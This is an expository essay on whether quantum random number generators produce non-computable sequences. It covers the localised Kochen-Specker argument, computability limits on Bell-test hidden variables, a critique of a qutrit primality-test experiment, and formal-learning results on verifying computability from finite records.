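In *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2012), Abbott, Calude and colleagues try to strengthen "with probability one" to "with certainty". They start from a 1967 theorem by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker, who also discovered Specker sequences.

The theorem applies to a qutrit, a quantum system with three distinguishable states. Each direction in a three-dimensional space represents a yes-or-no question about the system. If three directions are perpendicular to each other, an experimenter can ask their three questions together, and exactly one answer will be "yes".

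Suppose every question has an answer before anyone asks it, and that this answer is non-contextual, meaning it does not depend on which other questions the experimenter asks alongside it. We could then mark every direction "yes" or "no" so that each perpendicular triple contained exactly one "yes". Kochen and Specker found a set of 117 directions that no one can mark this way. So at least one of the questions has no pre-existing, non-contextual answer, but the theorem does not identify which one. Abbott and colleagues remark that a demon could give definite answers to all the questions experimenters actually ask and leave only unasked questions without answers.

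Their localised version of the theorem excludes the demon. If an experimenter prepares the system so that question a will certainly get the answer "yes", then question b has no pre-existing answer unless its direction is parallel or perpendicular to that of a. The 2012 proof covers angles between about 37 and 53 degrees, and later work by Abbott, Calude and Svozil extended it to all the other angles.

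For the smallest of these angles, the proof takes a as the direction (1, 0, 0) and b as (3, 2, 1), and assumes that both answers are "yes". The direction (0, 1, −1) is perpendicular to a, and (1, −1, −1) is perpendicular to b, so both must be "no". These two directions are perpendicular to each other and to (2, 1, 1), which must therefore be "yes". Repeating such steps through 24 triples leads to the triple (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), in which every answer must be "no". This is impossible, so a and b cannot both be "yes".

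The answer to b cannot be "no" either. Let c be the direction perpendicular to b in the plane that contains a and b. The direction perpendicular to both b and c is also perpendicular to a, so its answer is "no". If b were "no" as well, c would have to be "yes", but an argument like the first shows that a and c cannot both be "yes". So b has no pre-existing value, and Abbott and colleagues call such a quantity "value indefinite".

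### From indefinite values to a non-computable record

The random number generator they propose uses particles whose spin along any axis can be −1, 0 or 1. An experimenter prepares a particle with spin 0 along one axis and measures its spin along a perpendicular axis. According to quantum theory, the result is 1 or −1 with equal probability and never 0. The localised theorem implies that neither possible result exists before the measurement. The experimenter records each result as a binary digit and repeats the procedure with a new particle, ideally forever.

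To conclude that the record is non-computable, Abbott and colleagues need a link between computability and pre-existing values. They adapt it from Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, who argued in 1935 that if we can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing the system, then something in reality corresponds to that quantity. In the adapted version, if a computable function gives the result of every measurement in the sequence, then each result had a definite value beforehand. A computable record would therefore contradict the localised theorem, as would a record with infinitely many entries that a program could give, so the record is bi-immune.

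*A New Quantum Random Number Generator Certified by Value Indefiniteness* (2020) gives a stronger result for a version with three possible digits. No program can list infinitely many places where a given digit appears, or infinitely many places where it does not. Ordinary bi-immunity does not guarantee this. If a bi-immune sequence contains only 0s and 1s, a program can list every place as one where the digit 2 does not appear.

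Bi-immunity is also much weaker than algorithmic randomness. If we write each entry of a bi-immune binary sequence twice in a row, the new sequence is still bi-immune, but we can describe any stretch of it in about half its length. Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021) note in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability* that nobody knows whether any quantum generator produces algorithmically random sequences with certainty.

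The argument is weakest where it links computability to pre-existing values. Einstein and his colleagues wrote about what someone can predict, but the adapted version requires only that a suitable program exist, even if nobody could find it. If a coin happened to land heads forever, the record would be computable, and this would not show that the tosses were fixed in advance. Such a record has probability zero, but the argument was meant to improve on a probability-one result, and it does so by assuming that such coincidences don't happen.

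Abbott and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing it to the theory of gases, in which every particle has a definite position and speed even though nobody can list them all. But the positions and speeds in a gas cause the later measurements, whereas a program that matches a record may have no connection with what produced it. In *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018) accept that certainty alone would make no observable difference to finite strings.

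Agüero Trejo and colleagues also state that no single digit of the record can be predicted. Since any single digit is computable, they mean that nobody can prove in advance that a program's prediction of a digit will be right.

### Ways to reject the argument

A defender of hidden variables can deny that definite values must be non-contextual. In Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, particles always have exact positions, but the result of a measurement also depends on the whole experimental arrangement. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge this option but do not take it. They also assume that every measurement has a single result, which defenders of the many-worlds interpretation deny. If every possible result occurs in some world, so does every possible record, including the computable ones.

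The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued since the 1990s that a short program may compute the whole universe, with a pseudorandom generator supplying the events that look random. The program could take the whole experimental arrangement into account, so the results would be contextual. It might also compute each result only at the moment of measurement, as a computer game can generate a landscape from a fixed rule when the player arrives. A computable result therefore need not be a value the particle had before the measurement.

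The Kochen-Specker theorem therefore does not rule out pseudorandom physics. Experiments on pairs of distant particles provide a stronger argument against it.

### Computable hidden variables and faster-than-light messages

In a Bell test, two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, each choose one of two settings for a measuring device and record one of two results. John Bell proved in 1964 that some correlations predicted by quantum theory cannot arise if each result depends only on local conditions and pre-existing properties. Experiments have confirmed these correlations. A deterministic explanation must normally let the result on at least one side depend on the setting on the other. This influence could stay hidden, because Alice and Bob can use it to send messages only if they know enough about the rule that produces the results.

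Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016) prove in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, which appeared in a journal in 2017, that a computable rule could not stay hidden in this way. Suppose Bob's results depend on Alice's settings, and that a program can compute his results within a time limit that he and Alice know. They can then send a message as follows:

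1. In some rounds, they use settings that they agreed on beforehand. Bob goes through a list of all programs that run within the time limit and chooses the first one that matches every result so far. After finitely many mistakes, he settles on a program that predicts his results.
2. In other rounds, Alice uses the next digit of her message as her setting. Bob looks for a setting of his own at which his program predicts different results for Alice's two settings. If he finds one, he uses it, and his result reveals hers.

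The order of these rounds must be hard to predict. If all the learning rounds had odd numbers, for example, Bob might settle on a program that was right in odd rounds and wrong in even ones. A program that takes longer than the limit can compute a schedule that no program within the limit can predict, so Alice and Bob can avoid this problem without true randomness.

Bob finds the right program after some finite time, though he never knows when he has found it. So if he and Alice are far enough apart, the message reaches him before light could. Bendersky and colleagues conclude that if such messages are impossible, a deterministic model of these correlations must be non-computable. They note that a deterministic model can match quantum theory exactly if it need not be computable.

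Their result needs the time limit because no method can learn every computable rule from its outputs. To justify the limit, they cite a bound on how many operations per second a given mass can perform. But this bound applies to computers inside the universe, and a law of nature need not run on one. The method would also be far too slow in practice, because Bob might have to try every string of up to 100 binary digits as a program, and there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of them. The absence of any noticed messages of this kind is therefore only weak evidence against a computable rule, and the argument has to rely on the principle that such messages are impossible.

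Alice must also be free to choose her settings. If one program computes both her choices and the measurement results, it can correlate them without any influence passing between the two sides. Someone who shares Schmidhuber's view would naturally reply this way, but the same reasoning would let people explain away almost any controlled experiment, since the program could also have matched the patients in a drug trial to their treatments.

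Bohmian mechanics avoids the problem in another way. It is deterministic, but the particles' starting positions are random and nobody can know them exactly. Any non-computability in the results can then come from the starting positions, as it does with the pebble on the table.

*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) contains a related theorem about some Bell experiments. If the settings form incompressible sequences and signalling is impossible, then the results are non-computable, even for a program with access to the settings. Incompressible settings are already non-computable, so the theorem assumes non-computability and does not show that it exists.

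### The qutrit experiment

A proof about a physical device holds only if its physical assumptions do, so Agüero Trejo and colleagues looked for experimental support. They accept that no statistical test can detect non-computability, because non-computability does not depend on any finite part of a sequence. They instead compared how digits from different sources perform in a test for prime numbers.

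Their qutrit was a superconducting circuit cooled to about 0.02 degrees above absolute zero, and its three lowest energy levels served as the three states. Microwave pulses prepared the circuit for each measurement, and a neural network identified the energy level from the readout signal. Each cycle took 3.2 millionths of a second, so the device could produce 2³² results (about 4.3 billion) in roughly four hours. The experimenters compared ten strings of 2³² binary digits from the qutrit with ten from SHA3, a cryptographic function, and ten from the pseudorandom generator in the Python programming language.

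The Solovay-Strassen primality test checks whether an odd number n is prime using trial numbers between 1 and n − 1. For each trial number i, a computer raises i to the power (n − 1)/2, divides by n and compares the remainder with a quantity called the Jacobi symbol, which it can calculate quickly. The two always agree if n is prime, but they disagree for at least half of the trial numbers if it isn't. A trial number that wrongly makes n look prime is called a liar.

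For n = 9, the power is 4, and the Jacobi symbol is 1 for every trial number that is not a multiple of 3. The trial number 2 gives 2⁴ = 16, which leaves a remainder of 7, so 9 is not prime. The trial number 8 gives 8⁴ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 1, so 8 is a liar. The only other liar is 1. Multiples of 3 are not liars because they share a factor with 9.

Agüero Trejo and colleagues cut each string into short overlapping windows and turned every window into a series of trial numbers. They counted a window as a liar if all its trial numbers were liars. For the number 9, the qutrit strings contained 536.4 such windows on average, compared with 265.6 for SHA3 and 260.1 for Python. A standard test for a difference between two data sets gave a p-value of 0.0047 for the qutrit against each of the other sources, just below the team's chosen threshold of 0.005. They concluded that quantum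 randomness has an advantage over the best pseudorandom generators.

### Do random strings produce more liars?

The theorem behind the experiment implies the opposite. In 1978 Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that if a long enough string has no description much shorter than itself, testing n with trial numbers made from it always correctly shows whether n is prime. Very few strings make the test give a wrong answer for n, so we can describe any one of them by giving n and the string's position on a list of them. This takes fewer digits than writing out the string, so the string cannot be algorithmically random.

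If a liar window indicates anything, it therefore indicates a failure of randomness. In 2018, Abbott and colleagues called each one a "violation" of the theorem. Kavulich and colleagues suggest using liar windows to detect a lack of algorithmic randomness.

The theorem still allows random sources to produce liars, because the windows are so short. For the number 9, each window has 40 binary digits. The computer rewrites it in base 8 and adds 1 to every digit except the leading one, which gives up to 13 trial numbers between 1 and 8. If the computer drops leading zeros, as people do when writing numbers, 65,530 of the 2⁴⁰ possible windows are liars. Fair coin tosses produce every window equally often, so 2³² windows would contain about 256 liars on average (65,530/2⁸). The frequencies that Kavulich and colleagues measured in other sources, 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ per window for the number 9 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸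 for the number 15, agree with this calculation.

| Number tested | Fair coin tosses (calculated) | SHA3 | Python | Qutrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 256 | 265.6 | 260.1 | 536.4 |
| 15 | 62 | 60.3 | 58.0 | 131.9 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two pseudorandom sources performed almost exactly as truly random strings would, but the qutrit produced about twice as many liars as expected for 9 and 15. The experiment therefore found a difference between the qutrit's output and fair coin tosses.

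Agüero Trejo and colleagues attribute the higher count to a better source of randomness repeating itself less and so supplying more distinct trial numbers. This effect is far too small to explain the difference. With 2⁴⁰ possible windows, only about 0.2% of the 2³² windows in a truly random string would be repeats, so a source with no repeats would supply only about 0.2% more distinct trial numbers.

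They also describe their test as non-statistical, but for the number 9 it only counts how often 65,530 particular patterns occur. A computable sequence such as Champernowne's can therefore pass it.

### Could the device explain the gap?

The liar windows for the number 9 consist mostly of the blocks 000 and 111, which represent the base-8 digits 0 and 7. A source that produces too many 0s, or that tends to repeat its previous bit, will therefore produce too many liars. If 55% of the bits were 0s and the bits were independent, the expected number of liars would be about 514. If 0s and 1s were equally common but each bit had a 51.5% chance of repeating the one before, the expected number would be about 532. Either defect alone would nearly account for the qutrit's 536.4.

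Errors of this size are plausible. The readout identified the lowest energy level correctly 95% of the time, the next 88% and the highest 78%. Misreadings occurred mainly because the circuit sometimes lost energy during the measurement. Suppose, as a simplification, that the two lower levels each occurred half the time and every misreading confused one with the other. The device would then report the lowest level in 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 53.5% of cases. If that level stood for 0, the expected liar count would rise from 256 to about 384. The real device had three results, so its bias also depended on which level each misreading reported and which results became 0s.

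Other quantum devices have similar faults. *Does True Randomness Exist?* (2024) reports a bias towards 0 in random digits from several IBM quantum computers.

The p-value also suggests that the device was unstable. With ten strings per source, it would have been about 0.00001 if every qutrit string had produced more liars than every string from the other source. It was 0.0047, which suggests that the two sets overlapped even though the qutrit's average was twice as high. The qutrit strings therefore probably differed a lot from one another. A device whose errors drifted between calibrations could produce this pattern.

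A simple check would be to swap all the 0s and 1s and repeat the test. The swap cannot change whether a sequence is computable, so if the difference changes, it must have a cause other than non-computability. Agüero Trejo and colleagues report neither this check nor the proportion of 0s in their strings. Device error is the most likely explanation of the difference, but nobody has confirmed it.

### Earlier and later tests

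Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010) had already claimed experimental support in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*. Abbott and colleagues were more cautious in the tests they published in 2018. They compared 80 strings of 2²⁶ digits from an earlier version of the qutrit generator with strings from four pseudorandom generators and with the binary digits of π.

One of their tests counted how many digits it took to show that 246,683 Carmichael numbers are not prime. These numbers easily pass a simpler test for primes. The quantum strings performed better than most of the others. After the researchers swapped the 0s and 1s, the quantum strings performed worse by about the same amount, so the researchers attributed the difference to bias in the device, which produced too many 0s.

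Another of their tests counted liar windows, as the 2023 experiment did. The quantum strings differed significantly from three of the other sources before the swap and from none of them after it. Abbott and colleagues found this result ambiguous, because they expected a bias to cause a difference in the opposite direction after the swap. But a bias need not cause an opposite difference if the computer drops leading zeros. In strings of 2³² digits with 55% 0s, about 514 liars would be expected for the number 9 before the swap and 283 after it, compared with 256 for a fair source. Bias towards 0 could therefore explain why the difference was clear before the swap and almost absent after it.

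Kavulich and colleagues repeated the tests with strings 25 times as long. Their main quantum source, at the Australian National University, measures fluctuations of light in a vacuum. They found no significant difference between this source and four pseudorandom generators. The source passes its raw results through a cryptographic function that evens out the digits, so the comparison is weak evidence about raw quantum results. But it shows that quantum origin alone does not double the number of liars.

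They also tested a short record from their own photon experiment by repeating it 26,214 times to make a long string. The original strings contained no liar windows. After the swap, one string had a single liar window, which the repetition turned into 26,214. Repetition can therefore greatly raise the count, although Agüero Trejo and colleagues cite the lack of liars in repetitive strings as evidence that more varied strings do better on the test.

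No other group seems to have repeated the 2023 experiment. In *Testing the 3D QRNG by Undoing*, Agüero Trejo, Calude and Stoica (2026) propose a different check for a new, photon-based version of the generator. Each photon would pass through the device and then through a mirror-image copy that reverses the process. If the photons come out in their original state, the device is probably carrying out the intended operation. This would support the physical assumptions in the proof, but it would not test whether the digits are non-computable.

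In *ND-Photonic QRNGs in a Noisy Environment*, Agüero Trejo, Calude and Stoica (2026) still cite the qutrit experiment as confirmation of the theory, but they also point out that value indefiniteness does not guarantee a good distribution of results. A quantum generator can therefore be biased and still produce a non-computable record, and a count of liar windows is affected only by the bias.

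## What can an ever-growing record of observations establish?

A longer record can rule out more programs, but every finite record fits some computable process and some non-computable one, so nobody can ever be certain which kind produced it. A weaker goal is to keep giving verdicts that eventually become right and stay right. An ideal observer can do this for every computable process, but no observer can also do it for every non-computable one. The prospects improve if the observer already knows that the source is either a program or a fair coin.

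### What a finite record leaves open

Suppose an instrument prints a 0 or a 1 every second, and the record so far is 0110. The endless record is computable if every later digit is 0, but non-computable if the later digits show, for each possible program in turn, whether it halts (1) or not (0). Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues (2014), in *Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics*, point out that every finite string, however long, has continuations of both kinds.

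Any method that gives a final verdict can be wrong, because the digits after the verdict might all be 0s, which would make the sequence computable, or might encode the solution to the halting problem, which would make it non-computable. Barrett and Huttegger (2019), in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, prove a general result of this kind for any property that some sequences have, others lack, and changing finitely many digits cannot affect. They state it for algorithms, but the proof only requires that the verdict come after finitely many digits, so unlimited computing power would not help.

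### Ruling out short programs

An observer can refute any finite number of programs by finding, for each one, a digit that differs from the program's output. For example, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁴⁰ binary strings of at most 40 bits, so there are fewer than 2⁴¹ programs of that length, or about 2.2 trillion. Each has at most a 1/2¹⁰⁰ chance of matching 100 tosses of a fair coin, so the chance that any of them matches is less than 2⁴¹/2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁹, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

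Checking a particular record is harder, because some programs take a very long time to print 100 digits and others never do. A computer cannot always tell the slow programs from those that will never print the digits, but it can check whether any program up to a given length prints them within a fixed time limit. At a billion programs per second, testing every program of at most 40 bits would take 37 minutes, and testing every program of at most 80 bits would take 77 million years.

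A longer record can rule out longer programs, but some programs always remain. One of them stores the whole record, prints it and then prints 0s forever, and it is only slightly longer than the record. The failure of short programs is also not evidence that the digits came from a coin rather than a good cipher. Almost certainly, no program of at most 40 bits would produce the first 100 digits of a ChaCha20 stream either, because the cipher's code and key are much longer than that.

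### Settling on an answer without announcing it

In 1965 Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam each described a standard of success that does not require certainty. A method gives a verdict after every observation and may change it each time. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right verdict, even though nobody can tell that it has made its last change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* names Putnam, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly among the philosophers who built a theory of scientific reasoning on such ideas.

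Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, distinguish several standards, which simple hypotheses about a record of 0s and 1s can illustrate:

| Standard | What the method must do | A hypothesis that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification with certainty | Announce "true" at some point if the hypothesis is true, and never if it is false | A 1 will appear |
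| Refutation with certainty | Announce "false" at some point if the hypothesis is false, and never if it is true | No 1 will appear |
| Decision in the limit | Settle on the right verdict in every case | Exactly one 1 will appear |
| Verification in the limit | Settle on "true" if the hypothesis is true, and only then | Only finitely many 1s will appear |
| Refutation in the limit | Settle on "false" if the hypothesis is false, and only then | Infinitely many 1s will appear |

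Decision with certainty, which requires a correct final announcement in every case, is possible for a hypothesis such as "the tenth digit is 1".

A method can decide in the limit whether exactly one 1 will appear by outputting "false" until the first 1, "true" after it, and "false" again if a second 1 appears. The output changes at most twice, but while it is "true", the observations so far can never rule out another 1.

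If the hypothesis is that only finitely many 1s will appear, a method can answer "true" after each 0 and "false" after each 1. It settles on "true" if the 1s stop. If they never stop, it keeps returning to "false", but it may also keep returning to "true". No method can settle on "false" exactly when the hypothesis is false. Kelly and Schulte prove this by imagining a demon who chooses the digits. In this example, the demon supplies a 0 whenever the method answers "false" and a 1 otherwise. If the method settles on "false", only 0s follow, so the hypothesis is true and the method is wrong. If it doesn't, infinitely many 1s appear, so the hypothesis is false and the method should have settled on "false".

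Kelly argues in *Uncomputability* that non-computable problems in mathematics resemble empirical problems that no amount of evidence can settle with certainty. A person can watch a program run for a year without learning whether it will ever halt. But a person who answers "it never halts" until the program halts, and "it halts" from then on, eventually gives the right answer for any program and sticks to it.

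### How an observer can settle on "computable"

In a thought experiment, an ideal observer has a list of all the programs that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The observer keeps track of the first program on the list that matches every digit so far. After each new digit, the observer's verdict is "non-computable" if the digit rules that program out and "computable" if it doesn't.

Suppose the first three programs print 0000…, 1111… and 0101…, and the record begins 0101. The first digit fits program 1. The second digit contradicts program 1, and the first digit already ruled out program 2, so the guess moves to program 3 and the verdict is "non-computable". The next two digits fit program 3, so the verdict returns to "computable".

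If the endless record is computable, some program on the list prints it, say number 5,000. The finger never passes that program, so it moves at most 4,999 times and the observer settles on "computable". If the record is non-computable, every program eventually gets a digit wrong, so the finger moves infinitely often and the observer never settles on "computable". "This record is computable" is therefore verifiable in the limit. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* calls this strategy learning by enumeration and notes that, if the record is computable, the observer also ends up predicting every new digit correctly.

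When the record is non-computable, however, the observer may stay with one program for billions of digits before it makes a mistake. Throughout that time the observer's verdict is "computable", so the observer may never settle on "non-computable".

### Why nobody can settle on "non-computable"

Suppose someone claims to have a better method, which settles on "non-computable" whenever that is true and only then. An adversary can build a record on which it fails:

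1. The adversary supplies 0s. If they continued forever, the record would be computable, so the method must at some point give a verdict other than "non-computable". The adversary waits for this to happen.
2. The adversary then adds one digit that differs from the digit program 1 prints in that place.
3. The adversary supplies 0s again until the method gives another verdict other than "non-computable", then adds a digit that contradicts program 2, and continues in this way through the whole list.

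The finished record differs from the output of every program, so it is non-computable. But the method has given a verdict other than "non-computable" infinitely many times, so it has not settled on the right answer. This is a Baire category argument. It works because every finite beginning of a record has a computable continuation, and it holds however powerful the method is.

For this question, it is too lenient to require only that a method succeed with probability one. Someone who always says "non-computable" without looking at a single digit meets that standard for fair coin tosses, but has learned nothing from the record. One could defend the standard on the grounds that records in nature are not chosen to defeat the method. Kelly and Schulte leave open whether it is too lenient or the demand for success on every possible record is too strict.

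Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, was not persuaded that computability should be as important as probability in accounts of scientific inquiry. He may be right about most of science, but the hypothesis considered here is itself about computability.

### Observers who have only computers

The ideal observer's list is itself non-computable. If a program could list all the programs that print endless sequences, another program could use that list to print a sequence whose first digit differs from program 1's first digit, whose second differs from program 2's second, and so on. This sequence would be computable, but no program on the list would print it. An observer could use a list of all programs instead, but then the finger might stay forever on a program that had matched every digit so far and would never print another.

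No computable method can settle on "computable" exactly when the endless record is computable. Suppose a program F could, giving a verdict after every digit. Every finite record has a non-computable continuation, on which F must not settle on "computable". Some finite continuation therefore makes F give a verdict other than "computable". A second program can find one by trying all finite continuations, shortest first, then add it to the record and repeat the search. The resulting endless record is computable because a program generates it, but F never settles on "computable" because it gives other verdicts infinitely often.

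Predicting the next digit is difficult for similar reasons. Belot credits Karlis Podnieks with proving in 1974 that no computable predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every computable sequence. A year later, Podnieks found a computable predictor whose share of failures falls to zero on every computable sequence. After n digits, it has tried only about the first log₂ n programs, and it drops each one after a single wrong prediction. It therefore makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million digits. But it may get stuck and give no prediction until it reaches the right program. For program 1,000, that could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ digits.

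A known time limit would solve the problem, because a computer could rule out every program that exceeds it. Such a limit solved the problem for Bob in the scheme for sending messages faster than light. Bendersky and colleagues use this idea to describe a loophole in Bell tests. If Alice and Bob choose their settings by computer, a dishonest supplier could build devices that learn to predict the settings and then fake the quantum correlations.

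### Testing a particular theory

A theory can also predict every observation exactly, even if no program can derive all the predictions. Penrose's toy universe is an example. Kelly and Schulte found that a computer's ability to test such a theory depends on how many readings each observation can have.

If the number of possible readings is finite, a theory that a computer can verify in the limit must have computable predictions. Suppose the readings are 0s and 1s, and the computer always answers "true" from the 50th digit onwards if the record agrees with the theory. A program can then find the theory's tenth prediction by building a tree of all possible records and cutting off any branch where the computer gives another answer at or after the 50th digit. It never cuts off the branch that the theory predicts. As the program extends the tree, all branches with a different tenth digit are eventually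 cut off, so the remaining branches all have the predicted tenth digit.

The wrong branches must die out because of König's lemma, which implies that if a tree has finitely many branches at each fork and never stops growing, it contains an endless path. If the branches with the wrong tenth digit kept growing, they would contain such a path, and on it the computer would settle on "true" although the theory was false.

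A computer may still be able to refute a non-computable theory in the limit. Kelly and Schulte describe a theory that predicts the nth digit will be 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. If a digit is 0 but its program halts, running the program will eventually reveal this, and the computer outputs "false" from then on. To detect a wrong 1, the computer waits for the first program marked 1 to halt, then the next one marked 1, and so on. It outputs "false" while it waits and "true" once each time a program halts. If one of these programs never halts, the computer settles on "false". If every digit is right, it alternates between the two outputs forever.

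The result is different if a reading can be any whole number. Consider a theory that predicts the number of steps program n takes before it halts, or 0 if it never halts. If the reading is 7, a computer runs the program for seven steps and checks whether it halts at the seventh. If the reading is 0, the computer keeps running the program in the background while it checks other readings. The computer eventually detects any wrong reading and never rejects a correct record. It can therefore refute this theory with certainty, although no program can derive all the predictions.

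Kelly and Schulte use the same idea for a theory whose predictions encode whether each statement of arithmetic is true. Each reading combines one of these truth values with a number that helps the computer check it. Some checks also depend on later readings, so the computer may not detect an incorrect reading until more data arrive.

They prove that no reliable computable method can reject this theory as soon as the record contradicts it. The usual rules of Bayesian reasoning require this immediate rejection, because a theory's probability must fall to zero once the evidence contradicts it. A computer that follows those rules therefore cannot always converge on the truth about this theory, although a simpler computable method can.

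Probably no real instrument can take advantage of this. An eight-digit display has only 100 million possible readings, so the result for finitely many readings applies. An instrument could send a larger number as a series of clicks followed by a pause. But if program n never halts and a faulty instrument clicks forever, the computer will wait forever for the number to end. The computer could refute the theory with certainty only if every number were guaranteed to end, and no finite record can guarantee that. Kelly and Schulte ask whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest behaves like their example.

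### A black box that prints a non-computable number

Leshem (2018), in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, considers a black box that supposedly prints the binary digits of a particular non-computable number. He proves that no computable procedure can settle on "accept" if the box prints those digits and on "reject" if it does not. This follows from Kelly and Schulte's theorem for finitely many readings, since such a procedure would verify in the limit that the box prints them.

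Leshem goes too far in concluding that if the physical Church-Turing thesis is false, scientists will have to revise Karl Popper's account of how experiments refute theories. If the number encodes the halting problem, a computer can use the method described above to settle on "reject" whenever the box is wrong, but it cannot also settle on "accept" whenever the box is right. The theorem also covers only computable procedures. If the physical thesis is false, observers might have other devices to help them, provided they had some reason to trust them.

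Leshem also shows that some questions about non-computable sets are easier. Suppose repeated noisy measurements have an unknown average μ, and we want to know whether μ is a whole number n for which program n halts. A computable procedure can settle on the right answer with probability one. It tests whether the running average stays within a shrinking margin of a whole number. If so, it runs the program with that number and answers "no" unless the program halts. This works because the answer depends on at most one case of the halting problem, while the black box's number contains infinitely many.

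### Telling a program from a coin

Bendersky and colleagues found a way to distinguish a computable record from fair coin tosses in finite time. In their example, Alice sends Bob a series of qubits, choosing each one's state from the same pair. The pair is either the two basic states, 0 and 1, or two equal combinations of them, + and −. Bob can find out which pair she is using if a computer makes the choices, but quantum theory implies that no measurement can reveal it if she makes each choice at random.

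He measures the qubits alternately, testing one for 0 or 1 and the next for + or −. The measurement that matches Alice's pair gives him every second digit of her computer's sequence, which is computable. The other measurement gives him results like fair coin tosses. He then has to work out which of the two records came from a program.

In a simplified version of their protocol, Bob numbers all programs and chooses a safety margin c. He accepts a record as computable if, for some k, program k prints the record's first k + c digits. Some programs never print that many digits, and if he tested programs one after another, he could wait forever on one of them. He therefore runs more and more programs for more and more steps, as in the search for halting programs.

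The chance that coin tosses match program k this far is at most 1/2ᵏ⁺ᶜ, and these chances add up over all k to at most 1/2ᶜ. If c is 20, Bob's chance of accepting the coin's record is less than one in a million. He always reaches a verdict, because the program that generates the computable record is somewhere on his list.

The simplified version needs far too many digits, because a 40-bit program can have a number above a trillion. Bendersky and colleagues use the program's length instead. A program of ℓ bits must match the first kℓ digits, where k is now a number that Bob fixes in advance. There are 2ᶫ programs of length ℓ, so the total chance of error is at most 1/(2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1). With k = 21, this is again about one in a million, but a 40-bit program has to match only 840 digits. The search can still take impractically long.

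Bob can use the protocol to certify that a record is computable, but never that it is non-computable. If both records came from fair coins, his search would probably go on forever, and he would never learn that it would fail. In Alice's game, he can conclude that the other record came from a coin only because he knows in advance that exactly one came from a program.

Bob's verdict of "computable" depends on the same knowledge. Suppose a coin lands heads only once in a million tosses on average. Its endless record is non-computable with probability one, but its first 840 tosses have a 99.9% chance of all being tails. A short program that prints only 0s would match them, and he would wrongly accept the record as computable. The error limit holds only if the alternative is a fair coin.

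Claus Schnorr's definition of randomness for endless sequences is slightly less strict than Per Martin-Löf's, so some sequences are random by Schnorr's definition but not by Martin-Löf's. A fair coin produces one of these with probability zero. Barrett and Huttegger imagine a law of nature that almost always produces them, and argue that no computable test could distinguish this law from a fair coin. They conclude that physicists might never have any evidence that quantum results are truly random.

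This conclusion seems too strong. If the imagined law gave every finite record the same probability as a fair coin, it would also produce these special sequences with probability zero. So it must give some finite records different probabilities, and an ideal observer who knew them could gather evidence for or against the law. The argument is more convincing for observers limited to computable tests.

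### A test with photons

López Grande, Senno and colleagues tested the protocol with faint pulses of light in *Distinguishing computable mixtures of quantum states* (2017). To avoid searching through all programs, they always used the random-number function of the mathematical software Matlab, with one of 1,024 starting values, called seeds. For each run, a quantum random number generator chose which pair of polarisations represented 0 and 1. "Alice" sent 320 digits, and "Bob" measured half of them in each of the two ways. He then compared both records with Matlab's output for each seed.

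Real detectors make mistakes, so Bob accepted a seed if at most 15% of the digits he compared were wrong. Bendersky and colleagues had shown that the protocol can tolerate mistakes in up to about 21% of the digits. If the mistakes are random, the record Bob receives is non-computable with probability one, even if a program produced the original digits. In that case, the protocol detects a computable signal inside a non-computable record.

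The team ran the experiment 3,100 times and analysed the results for values of k from 1 to 16. The share of wrong guesses always stayed below the theoretical limit for noisy records, but it rose unexpectedly at k = 7 and k = 14. Most mistakes came from the shortest seeds, which have one bit, so Bob compared only k digits with them. At k = 6, the 15% allowance was less than one digit, so the match had to be perfect. Six coin tosses match a given string with probability 1/64. At k = 7, he could allow one wrong digit, which raised the probability to 8/128, or 1/16. At k = 14, he could allow a second. A later experiment with 65,536 seeds gave similar results.

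Bob succeeded because he knew which generator Alice was using and had few seeds to try. If she had used ChaCha20 with an unknown key, he could never have finished the search. When no seed matched well enough, the team discarded the run as inconclusive. A failed search could not have shown that the digits were non-computable, because Bob tested only the programs on his list.

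## Could anyone verify a device that claims to solve the halting problem?

An observer who can choose the questions can test a device better than one who only sees a record of its output. Suppose a sealed box takes the text of any program and soon displays "halts" or "never halts". The observer can try it on problems that mathematicians have already solved, and can check some of its other answers by running the programs. These tests will expose some kinds of mistake, but no finite number of correct answers can show that the box solves the halting problem, so trust in it would have to come mainly from a theory of how it works.

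### A million correct answers

Davis (2006), in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, imagines the unveiling of the first hypercomputer, which its engineers guarantee will print a non-computable sequence. The audience can see only a finite part of the output, which can't settle whether the whole sequence is computable. Davis's earlier essay, *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), quotes the logician Dana Scott making essentially the same objection. The problem remains even if testers choose the questions, because a box that has answered a million questions correctly could contain only a table of those answers, which wouldn't help with the next question.

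The table can be small. Take the first million programs on some list, and suppose that 412,358 of them halt. A program that contains these two numbers can give all million answers. It runs the million programs side by side until 412,358 have stopped, then labels the rest "never halts". Each number has at most 20 binary digits, so the answers take about 40 digits plus a few lines of code. This program would be impractically slow, because it has to wait for the last of the 412,358 to stop. A box could answer promptly by storing each answer as one bit, which takes 125 kilobytes in total.

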